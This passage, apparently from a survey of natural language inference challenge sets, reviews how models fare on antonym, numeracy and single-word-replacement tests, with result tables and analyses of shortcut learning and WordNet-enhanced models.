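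Balazs and colleagues' model did much better than the others, but it isn't clear that it knew more antonyms. Every pair is a contradiction, so a model that answered "contradiction" whenever a single word changed would score 100%. To rule this out, the test would need control pairs in which a synonym replaces the word. Scores on challenge sets can also vary a good deal between training runs of the same model, as a later section explains.

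The baseline models also did better on antonyms in natural text, averaging 67% on the MultiNLI development pairs tagged for antonymy. Naik and colleagues suggest that annotation artifacts may have helped the models on these pairs. Crowdworkers also probably chose more familiar opposites than a program picking from WordNet would.

### Which antonyms the models recognized

Naik and colleagues compared the models of Balazs's and Chen's teams to see what made an antonym pair easy. Both models were right on 171 of the matched examples and both were wrong on 982. The Chen model's accuracy corresponds to about 181 correct answers, so the Balazs model also answered nearly all of those correctly.

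The 171 easy examples contain 84 different antonym pairs, and 89.8% of these also occur in contradictions in the training data. The 982 hard examples contain 617 different pairs, and 57.2% of these occur in training contradictions. Naik and colleagues conclude that the models succeed on antonyms they have seen in training and struggle to generalize to others.

The numbers support this. Working backwards gives about 428 pairs on the two lists that occurred in training contradictions, and only 75 of those (18%) were easy. About 3% of the pairs that didn't occur there were easy. So a pair was roughly six times as likely to be easy if it had appeared in training, but the models still failed on most of the pairs that had. Frequency seems to be part of the reason, since the pairs that Chen's model recognized were nearly twice as common in the training data as those that only the Balazs model recognized.

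Naik and colleagues also sorted 100 easy and 100 hard examples by type of antonym:

- **Complementary** antonyms leave no middle ground, like "alive" and "dead". They made up 99 of the easy examples and 73 of the hard ones.
- **Relational** antonyms describe one relationship from two sides, like "teacher" and "pupil". They made up 1 easy example and 20 hard ones.
- **Gradable** antonyms are two ends of a scale, like "hot" and "cold". There were 7 among the hard examples and none among the easy ones.

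Relational antonyms may look hard partly because the contradiction label is doubtful. One person can be both a teacher and a pupil, so "She is a teacher" doesn't clearly contradict "She is a pupil". Since most of the hard examples are complementary antonyms, the type of antonym can't be the main reason for the failures.

Later models do far better on this test. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports scores of 89.1% and 88.4% on the test's two halves.

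### Three rules for numbers

Few sentences in MultiNLI's development data involve quantities, so Naik and colleagues took premises from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. They dropped problems without a numerical answer or with a solution longer than three sentences, split the rest into sentences, and kept the roughly 40,000 that contained a number. From these, they kept only sentences that name a person, place or organization, because the others tend to be about abstract things. This left 2,500 premises.

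The rules change one number in a sentence and copy the rest. Take the premise "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags":

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 350 pounds | less than 750 pounds | Change the number, and add "less than" if the new one is higher or "more than" if it is lower |
| Contradiction | 350 pounds | 450 pounds | Change the number and add nothing |
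| Contradiction | 350 pounds | more than 350 pounds | Keep the number and add "more than" or "less than" |
| Neutral | less than 750 pounds | 350 pounds | Swap the two sentences of the entailment pair |

The program picks one of the two contradiction rules at random. The neutral rule works because a weight below 750 pounds may or may not be 350 pounds. All the rules treat numbers as exact, although someone with 450 pounds of cement also has 350 pounds in a looser sense.

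The resulting set has 7,596 pairs with balanced labels. Annotators judged 98 of 100 sampled pairs trivial for people, but every model scored below 33%. Five models were within a few points of 33%, while Nie and Bansal's model scored 21.2%.

Naik and colleagues examined the 4,337 errors that this model and the BiLSTM baseline both made. The models labelled 1,703 neutral pairs and 1,695 contradictions as entailments, which together account for 78.3% of the shared errors. Most of the rest were entailments containing "more than" or "less than" that the models labelled as contradictions. MultiNLI's crowdworkers often used those phrases when they had to write a false sentence, so the models had probably learned to associate them with contradiction.

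These two habits together can produce a score below chance. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 33%. Suppose a model instead answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and "entailment" otherwise. It gets every entailment wrong, every neutral pair wrong, and about half of the contradictions right:

$$\tfrac13(0) + \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12\right) = \tfrac16 \approx 17\%$$

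Nie and Bansal's model scored 21.2%, not far above that figure. No real model follows the rule so strictly, but the calculation shows that a model can do worse than guessing on this test without comparing any numbers.

### EQUATE and quantities in real text

Real text usually mixes numbers with other kinds of inference. Suppose a candidate has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted. A reader can conclude that the candidate won't reach 50%, but has to understand how vote counts work as well as compare two numbers. Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, collected 2,106 pairs involving quantities and combined them with the number stress test. The collection has five parts, three from natural text and two synthetic:

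- **RTE-Quant** comes from the older RTE datasets.
- **NewsNLI** pairs sentences from CNN articles with points from their summaries. In one pair, a reader has to work out that suspects aged 16 and 17 are "two teen suspects".
- **RedditNLI** pairs similar headlines from Reddit's economics forum.
- **The number stress test** is the one described above, with 7,500 pairs.
- **AwpNLI** turns arithmetic problems into pairs. If Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, the hypothesis that Gary has 18 dollars left is an entailment, and any other amount is a contradiction.

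RTE-Quant, NewsNLI and AwpNLI have only two labels, entailed or not. The neural models in the table had all trained on MultiNLI.

| Test | Pairs | Most common label | ESIM | OpenAI GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 57.8% | 54.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 50.7% | 62.0% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 58.4% | 45.6% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
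| Number stress test | 7,500 | 33.3% | 21.8% | 36.4% | 36.9% | 63.3% |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 71.5% |

On average, the neural models did no better than always giving the most common label. That baseline is hard to beat on RedditNLI, where one label is much more common than the others. The synthetic tests are balanced, so the models' poor results on them are easier to interpret. BERT scored 83.8% on matched MultiNLI but 36.9% on the number stress test. On AwpNLI, five networks, including InferSent and the BiLSTM baseline, scored exactly 50.7%, which suggests that they gave almost every pair the same label.

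Q-REAS is a system that Ravichander and colleagues built by hand for comparison. It extracts each quantity as a range with a unit, so "fewer than 10 apples" becomes anything up to 10 apples. It discards quantities whose units don't match, then looks for an equation that produces the hypothesis's number from the premise's numbers. On average, it scored 24.2 points higher than GPT on the synthetic tests and 8.1 points lower on the natural ones. Even with exact arithmetic, it got over a third of the number stress test wrong, so much of the difficulty must lie in working out which quantities to compare.

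Ravichander and colleagues also changed a number in 218 NewsNLI entailments, for example by raising a crash's death toll from 79 to 80 in the hypothesis. GPT labelled 72.0% of the original pairs correctly and 51.2% of the altered ones. They take this as a sign that it relied on words more than numbers. But 42.7% of its errors on the altered pairs were "neutral" answers. If those count as "not entailed", as they do in NewsNLI's own scoring, GPT's accuracy on the altered pairs is also about 72%. So it often detected the changed number, though it may have detected only a mismatch without comparing the two values.

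High scores on the number stress test don't show much arithmetic ability either. *Pre-Calc* (Veerendranath, Shah and Ghate, 2024) reports that BERT, after fine-tuning on examples from each test, scores 99.5% on the number stress test and 59.2% on AwpNLI. AwpNLI is harder because it requires calculation, but the three rules used to generate the number stress test also leave a pattern that a model can learn as a shortcut (discussed in a later section).

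### Forty-nine models in 2025

Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, decided against reusing the number stress test. The test's neutral pairs are all reversed entailments, so "less than" or "more than" in the premise reveals the label. Many premises also contain several numbers, like the one about Tim's cement, and changing only one can make the hypothesis ambiguous.

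They built a main set of 18,243 pairs covering five skills:

- **Arithmetic:** Sam had 9 dimes and got 7 more, so Sam has 16.
- **Quantifiers:** Rasik walked 20 m, so Rasik walked less than 80 m. These pairs follow rules like those of 2018, with extra variations such as "not more than" and quantifiers in both sentences. A quantifier in the premise can now go with any of the three labels.
- **Comparative reasoning:** Willy has 1,400 crayons and Lucy has 290, so Willy has more.
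- **Number words:** "16 shirts" means the same as "sixteen shirts".
- **Units:** 40 mm is the same as 4 cm.

The tests of comparative reasoning, number words and units have no neutral pairs. The 49 models include transformers fine-tuned on NLI data, general-purpose language models with up to about 12 billion parameters, and models specialized in mathematics. The prompts for the language models had no solved examples. They contained the premise, followed by a question about whether the hypothesis was true, with "True", "False" and "Maybe" as the possible answers.

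| Model | Arithmetic | Quantifiers | Comparative reasoning | Number words | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 42% | 41% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 37.2% | 58.0% | 68.4% | 93.9% | 82.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 45.1% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 88.9% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 44.0% | 66.7% | 80.1% | 93.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-instruct | 57.7% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 92.7% | 78.1% |
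| Gemma-2-9B-it | 65.1% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-instruct | 61.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

The larger language models clearly beat the fine-tuned ones only on arithmetic. On quantifiers, the skill closest to the 2018 test, DeBERTa-v3 had the best score of all 49 models but still got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

The next table shows what share of the pairs with each label the models got right, in the order entailment / neutral / contradiction.

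| Model | Arithmetic | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 40 / 42 / 52% | 66 / 35 / 94% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 48 / 63 / 32% | 65 / 26 / 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 78 / 75 / 48% | 57 / 32 / 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-instruct | 89 / 5 / 47% | 54 / 0 / 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-instruct | 78 / 0 / 71% | 74 / 0 / 85% |

(The quantifier figures for the last three models are less certain, because they imply overall accuracies 4 to 11 points below the published ones.)

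In 2018, Nie and Bansal's model and the BiLSTM baseline mostly erred on quantifiers by predicting entailment. DeBERTa-v3 instead predicts contradiction too often, labeling about 63% of the pairs as contradictions when only 41% were. It seems to treat two different numbers as a conflict even when they are compatible, as in "less than 80 m" and "less than 20 m".

The zeros for neutral pairs may have more to do with the prompt than with numbers. Qwen2.5-Math almost never labeled a neutral pair correctly in either task, as would be expected if it rarely answered "Maybe". Mahendra and colleagues chose the prompt by testing three versions on a sample of arithmetic pairs with a different model, Llama-2. But the format didn't prevent every model from labeling neutral pairs correctly, since Gemma got 75% of the neutral arithmetic pairs right. Neutral pairs were also the hardest in *Math Natural Language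 Inference* (2025), which tested language models on mathematical text. Llama-3 got 48% of the neutral pairs right and labeled 35% of them contradictions, while most models did very well on the other two labels.

### What improved with scale

Larger models generally did better, but by very different amounts. Between 3 and 11 billion parameters, Flan-T5 improved from 42.8% to 44.0% on arithmetic and from 62.0% to 66.7% on quantifiers, while its other scores changed by no more than two points. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2 gained far more between 2 and 9 billion parameters, rising from 21.1% to 65.1% on arithmetic and from 18.6% to 70.3% on comparative reasoning. The 18.6% is suspiciously low because comparative reasoning has only two correct labels, in equal numbers. The smaller model must often have answered "Maybe" or something unusable, so part of Gemma-2's apparent gain in numeracy is probably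 better use of the answer format.

The same caution applies to instruction tuning, which typically added 10 to 20 points. It raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2's arithmetic score from 33.8% to 65.1%. Newer versions of a model also tended to score higher than older ones.

Training in mathematics helped with arithmetic but not reliably with anything else. Qwen2.5-Math got 77.4% of the addition problems and 82.9% of the division problems right, compared with 69.0% and 31.1% for DeBERTa-v3. Nearly all the models did worse as the numbers grew from below 100 into the thousands and tens of thousands.

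Mahendra and colleagues also tested the effects of numbers and wording separately. They removed the numbers from 500 arithmetic pairs to make templates, wrote 500 equations, and combined each template with ten equations and each equation with ten templates. Accuracy varied more across templates than across equations, so the wording of a problem affected these models more than its numbers did.

### Having the information and using it

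A model can fail a comparison even when its internal state contains the answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% right, where guessing gives 50%. They made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained on each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

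This shows that the information was available, but not that the models could use it, since only the classifier had been trained on the task. Fine-tuning on the same task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without fine-tuning.

Units cause a similar problem. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less so when they were close. For one model, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict which of two metric lengths it would prefer when the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in its preferences.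 The true difference in length explained 2%, but it could not have explained much because it hardly varies among such close pairs. The 76% is still strong evidence that the model used the two cues separately. Each cue usually points to the right answer, much as word overlap does in MultiNLI, and the errors come where the cues conflict.

Extended reasoning helps considerably with longer numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all since superseded, on basic operations such as comparing, converting and adding numbers. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 got 92.5% right on numbers of ordinary length and 63.4% on longer ones. With extended reasoning, its score on longer numbers rose to 85.0%, but its score on ordinary ones fell to 86.4%, and it used about 21 times as many tokens.

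## Tests that change a single word

The antonym test of Naik and colleagues uses a program to take antonyms from WordNet, which sometimes picks words that are rare in a model's training data. When a model fails the test, it's therefore hard to tell whether the word was unfamiliar or the model had never learned how the two words are related. Glockner and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their Breaking NLI set. They took every premise from SNLI's training data and wrote each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with another word that occurs in the same data. A model trained on SNLI has therefore seen the premise and every word in the hypothesis, though it may not have seen the original word paired with its replacement.

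### Building the Breaking NLI set

Glockner and colleagues collected most of their replacement words from websites for people learning English and grouped them by topic, such as colors, drinks, rooms and countries. They also took some antonyms from WordNet. The kind of replacement determines the label they expected:

- **A synonym or a more general word** should give an entailment, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy".
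- **An antonym or another member of the same category** should give a contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone is now holding an electric guitar. This relies on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event.

They didn't aim for neutral pairs, but a few arose anyway. A couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne.

The replacement words vary widely in frequency. "Portugal" appears in one SNLI training example and "man" in 248,051, and the median is about 150. For countries and nationalities, Glockner and colleagues chose words with a geographical or cultural link, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain.

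Replacing a word blindly can produce nonsense. If "Jordan" becomes "Syria", a caption about Michael Jordan will mention "Michael Syria". To catch such cases, the program looked up each new two-word sequence in a list of word pairs from Wikipedia and discarded the sentence if a sequence occurred there fewer than ten times.

Three crowdworkers then answered three yes/no questions about each remaining pair:

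1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the new sentence add information to the original?
3. Is the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical?

Glockner and colleagues dropped a pair if even one worker answered "yes" to the last question. They labelled the remaining pairs according to the majority's answers. A pair was a contradiction if the sentences described different events. If the event was the same, the pair was neutral when the new sentence added information and an entailment when it didn't.

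The finished set has 8,193 pairs: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would get 94.1% of them right, compared with 87.7% of SNLI's test set.

### Results for models trained on SNLI

Glockner and colleagues tested two alignment models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, and one sentence encoder, the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which is closely related to Nie and Bansal's shortcut-stacked model. They trained each model three times: on SNLI alone, on SNLI with MultiNLI, and on SNLI with SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs made from science exam questions.

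| Model | Training data | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 60.1% |

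When trained only on SNLI, the models lost 22 to 33 points. Adding MultiNLI recovered 6 to 14 of those points, though it slightly lowered two of the three SNLI scores. MultiNLI nearly doubles the training data, and its wider range of genres probably adds word pairs that are rare in SNLI's photo captions.

Adding SciTail to the training data made little difference, which Glockner and colleagues attributed to its being a different kind of dataset. Its size and labels seem especially relevant. It is only about a twentieth the size of SNLI, and its pairs are all either entailments or neutral, so a model can hardly learn from it which words exclude each other.

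### Which words caused the trouble

The averages hide very large differences between categories. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, ran the same test on two more SNLI-trained sentence encoders, InferSent and their own HBMP. HBMP has three recurrent layers that each read the sentence's words afresh. The table combines the two sets of results.

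| Category | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked | InferSent | HBMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Rooms | 595 | 59.2% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Cardinals (five, seven) | 759 | 53.5% | 75.5% | 53.1% | 49.4% | 58.8% |
| Antonyms | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Nationalities | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
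| Countries | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| Planets | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 99.6% | 84.5% |
| All 14 categories | 8,193 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 65.6% | 65.1% |

Every model did well on colors, which photo captions often mention, and every model failed on ordinals. To explain these results, Glockner and colleagues examined the words themselves, focusing on contradictions and leaving out synonyms.

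**Similarity of the word vectors.** All three of their models start from ready-made word vectors, which place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. "India" and "Malaysia" occur in much the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are similar, although a man who starts his day in India doesn't start it in Malaysia. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

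which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. Decomposable Attention never adjusts its word vectors during training, so it should have the most trouble with close pairs. Its accuracy on contradictions does fall steadily as similarity rises:

| Cosine similarity of the two words | Contradictions recognized |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
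| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

Two words can have similar vectors because they mean the same thing or merely because they appear in the same contexts, and similarity alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. But the model got fewer than half of even the least similar pairs right, so similar vectors explain only part of its errors.

**Frequency in training.** ESIM does adjust its word vectors, so it can learn from SNLI that a particular pair of words signals a contradiction. Glockner and colleagues counted, for each replacement, how many training contradictions had the original word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis:

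| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

A handful of examples was enough for over 90% accuracy. But each pair of mutually exclusive words seems to need its own handful, and no training set can cover every such pair. Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn simple facts about words.

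It's also uncertain what ESIM learns from those examples. Shwartz (2019), one of the test's designers, points out in the talk *Fast Breaking and Slow Building of textual inference models* that "cat" alone is associated with contradiction in SNLI, because so many of the photos show dogs. A model could use that association to get "dog" and "cat" right without learning how the two are related.

Frequency can't explain why the five models in the category table differ on countries, since they all had the same SNLI training data. The three sentence encoders got between 66% and 81% right, and the two alignment models only 15% and 25%. This may be because an alignment model matches "Mexico" directly with "Peru" and finds two very similar vectors, whereas an encoder mixes each word with its context before the classifier compares the sentences. But this is a guess, since the pattern is weaker for nationalities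 and disappears for ordinals. One model's low score in a category doesn't show that SNLI lacks the necessary information, because another model may have found it there.

### Swapping the two words

The frequency analysis compares different words, and "red" and "blue" may be easier than "Mars" and "Venus" for many reasons besides their frequency as a pair. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the same words and changing their positions.

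Sanchez Carmona and colleagues looked for SNLI training pairs in which the premise contained one of two related words and the hypothesis contained the other, and swapped the two words. In one example, a girl hugs her brother "on a footbridge in a forest", which entails the hypothesis that some siblings are on a bridge. After the swap, the children are on a bridge and the hypothesis puts them on a footbridge, so the label becomes neutral. Swapping antonyms doesn't change the label. For example, if a game at sunset contradicts a game at sunrise, the reverse is also true. When one word named a kind of the other, as with "footbridge" and "bridge", the researchers labelled the swapped pairs by hand and threw out any that made no sense.

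Each test also has a second version that puts the two words into otherwise identical sentences, as in "A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A soccer game occurring at sunrise". The Breaking NLI set uses the same format.

The models were ESIM, Decomposable Attention and a conditional encoder, which reads the premise first and then the hypothesis in light of it. Their accuracies on SNLI's development set were 88.2%, 85.4% and 78.2%. The table gives their scores on the tests that keep the original sentences.

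| Test | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, original positions | 97.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% |
| Antonyms, swapped | 93.3% | 94.6% | 73.2% |
| Swapped antonyms in an order absent from training | 60.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Kind-of pairs, original positions | 89.8% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Kind-of pairs, swapped | 64.8% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| Swapped kind-of pairs whose label changed | 31.5% | 50.9% | 27.1% |

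The original pairs come from the training data, so some loss is to be expected once a pair becomes new. But that can't account for a fall to 31.5% in a model that gets 88.2% of ordinary new examples right. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues examined three factors:

- **Insensitivity** is the tendency to repeat the answer to the original pair after the swap.
- **Unseen pairs** are word pairs that never occur in the training data in their new order.
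- **Polarity** is the label that a word pair most often has in the training data. A model may answer with that label whatever the sentences mean.

Insensitivity to the swap fits the kind-of results well. Swapping changed the correct label in about 42% of those pairs, and ESIM and the conditional encoder scored below 33% on the pairs whose label changed. Insensitivity can also inflate a model's score on antonyms, because swapped antonyms are still contradictions and a model that ignores the swap loses no accuracy. To test this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one antonym with a word related to the other. A premise about an elderly woman contradicts a hypothesis about "a young mother" but is neutral towards one about "an aged mother". In one of the two sets made this way, ESIM correctly labelled 55.4% of the pairs whose label had changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it repeated its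 earlier answer.

The models handled the swap better when the two sentences were identical except for the swapped words. Decomposable Attention's accuracy on kind-of pairs whose label changed rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues compare the models' behavior to nearest-neighbor prediction, in which a system finds the most similar stored example and repeats its label. That would explain why the models did worst on sentences that closely resembled training pairs.

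Swapped antonyms give the clearest evidence about unseen pairs. Decomposable Attention got 567 of 580 right (98%) when the training data contained the pair in its new order, but 20 of 40 (50%) when the training data contained it only in the opposite order. The model had therefore not learned that if "sunset" excludes "sunrise", then "sunrise" excludes "sunset". Forty pairs is a small sample, but the difference is large.

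Decomposable Attention scored 41.6% on the antonyms in the Breaking NLI set but 95.8% on those in a test by Sanchez Carmona and colleagues. Both tests pair an SNLI sentence with a copy that has one word changed, and both studies used a version of the model with fixed word vectors. The most obvious difference is that Sanchez Carmona and colleagues took their antonym pairs from contradictions in the training data.

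They found no such problem with unseen kind-of pairs, on which all three models scored slightly higher than on swapped kind-of pairs overall. They suggest that ready-made word vectors contain information about which words are more general. However, these scores come from only 36 pairs, and in the copied sentences the models scored 5 to 12 points lower on the unseen pairs. Neither difference is statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the models handle new kind-of pairs well.

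The evidence that models rely on polarity is mixed. A model that followed polarity alone would score 89% on the swapped antonyms, and Decomposable Attention scored 63.7% on the 69 pairs whose polarity didn't match the correct label. But 40 of those 69 are the unseen pairs, which have no polarity. On the other 29 it got 24 right, or 83%, which is still high, though below its 98.5% on pairs with a matching polarity. Better evidence comes from the antonyms in their original order, where every pair is familiar. On those with a misleading polarity, apparently 20 of them, ESIM scored 90% in the original sentences and 40% in the copied ones. It seems to rely on a pair's usual label when the rest of the sentence provides no other information.

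### Adding word knowledge from WordNet

If the models failed for lack of word knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. Glockner and colleagues tried this in the simplest way, with a rule that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and does no learning at all:

- It answers "entailment" if the words are synonyms or the new one is more general.
- It answers "neutral" if the new word is more specific.
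- It answers "contradiction" if the words are antonyms or have a common ancestor within two steps in WordNet's hierarchy, as two drinks do.

Pairs with no listed relation count as wrong. The rule scored 85.8%, about 20 points higher than the best of the three neural models trained on SNLI alone.

This shows that a dictionary of word relations contains most of the information the test requires. But the rule has an unfair advantage, because Glockner and colleagues identify the changed word for it, while a neural model has to find it. WordNet also supplied 706 of the antonym pairs.

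KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model, is a fairer comparison. Chen, Ling and colleagues built it by adding WordNet to ESIM in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017). For every premise word $i$ and hypothesis word $j$, KIM has five numbers, $r_{ij}$, one for each relation: synonym, antonym, more general, more specific, and sibling (a different word with the same parent, like "dog" and "wolf"). The synonym, antonym and sibling numbers are 0 or 1. The other two are $1 - n/8$ for words $n$ steps apart, so "dog" and "canid" get 0.875 and "dog" and "carnivore" get 0.75.

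These numbers enter the model at three points. In the attention step, the similarity score between two words gets a bonus $\lambda$ if WordNet lists any relation between them:

$$e_{ij} = a_i^{T} b_j + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r_{ij} \neq 0)$$

The bonus makes KIM more likely to align "wheat" with "corn", but it says nothing about which relation they have. That information enters in the next step. When KIM compares premise word $i$ with its counterparts in the hypothesis, it also receives the relations themselves, averaged with the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$:

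$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Finally, the relations influence how much weight each word gets when KIM combines its comparisons into one prediction. KIM has to learn from SNLI what each relation implies, for example that siblings contradict each other, because these rules aren't programmed in. It can then apply what it learned to word pairs that don't appear in SNLI.

KIM, which uses WordNet, scored 88.6% on SNLI's test set, and ESIM, which does not, scored 88.0%, so WordNet seemed to help very little. On the Breaking NLI set, KIM scored 83.5% and ESIM, with the same training data, scored 65.6%. SNLI's test set apparently contains few examples that depend on word pairs missing from its training set, so a model that doesn't know how those words are related can still score almost as well.

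Chen and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets support the same conclusion. With 0.8% of SNLI, or about 4,000 pairs, adding WordNet raised accuracy on the ordinary test set from 62.4% to 72.6%. Of the three additions, the relations in the comparison step helped most, giving 70.3% on their own, while the attention bonus alone gave 66.6% and the weighting alone 63.4%. With more data, only the relations in the comparison step still produced a significant gain. A model can learn much of what WordNet contains from SNLI, as long as the test uses the same words.

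| Category | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Antonyms | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Vegetables | 31.2% | 79.8% | 86.2% |
| Countries | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| All 14 categories | 65.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

Always answering "contradiction" would score 87%, more than either KIM or the rule (discussed in a later section). But KIM also labelled 92.1% of the synonym pairs correctly, so it can't simply have become more inclined to answer "contradiction" whenever a word changes.

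KIM's remaining errors have at least two causes. In *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that some word pairs, such as "sun-lit" and "moon-lit", aren't in WordNet. Others, such as "South Korean" and "North Korean", are in WordNet, but KIM's attention gave them too little weight. On the planet examples, the rule got all 60 right and KIM only three. This may be partly because KIM counts words as siblings only if they share a parent, while the rule also accepts a shared grandparent.

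Models can also get this knowledge without WordNet. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports 94.2% for the large version of BERT, which has no list of word relations. WordNet also doesn't make a model robust in general. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that models, including KIM, do much worse on NLI datasets they weren't trained on.

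### Why high synonym scores prove little

Synonyms are the only category where KIM did worse than ESIM. ESIM scored 99.7% on them, far above the 70.5% of a rule that consults a dictionary, but Glockner and colleagues doubt that ESIM recognized the synonyms. The two sentences in every pair are nearly identical, so the usual word-overlap bias is enough to get the synonyms right.

Li and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. They trained their own copy of ESIM on SNLI and published two figures for each label: *recall*, the share of pairs with that label that the model found, and *precision*, the share of its answers with that label that were correct. For entailment, ESIM's recall was 99.4% and its precision 22.6%. It found about 976 of the 982 entailments, but to do so it must have answered "entailment" around

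$$\frac{976}{0.226} \approx 4{,}300$$

times, on more than half of the test set. It labelled only 46.6% of the contradictions correctly, and false entailments made up most of its errors on the rest. (These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 53% for this copy of ESIM, well below the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues measured. Small differences between two versions of a model evidently matter a great deal on this test.)

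Li and colleagues also tried exchanging premise and hypothesis. Synonyms such as "sad" and "unhappy" don't suit this test because they imply each other. They read all 982 entailments and found only 32 that hold in just one direction, such as a change from "champagne" to "wine". A model that understands the relation should answer "entailment" for these pairs only before the exchange. After it, the share of "entailment" answers fell by 78 points for KIM, by only 25 for ESIM, and not at all for another encoder trained on SNLI. So ESIM usually gave the same answer in both directions. The exact figures are unreliable with only 32 pairs, but the gap between KIM and ESIM is large enough to take seriously.

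The Breaking NLI set is a much better test of whether a model recognizes mutually exclusive words than of whether it recognizes synonyms. Testing synonyms properly would require many more pairs in which an equally small change makes the hypothesis neutral, and the set has only 47 neutral pairs of any kind.

### Replacing the same word in both sentences

A newer test requires no word knowledge. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replace a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis, so that "girl", for example, becomes "woman" in both. The label and the overlap between the sentences stay the same. They object that the replacements of Glockner and colleagues changed the reasoning a pair requires, so a lower score might reflect a harder problem.

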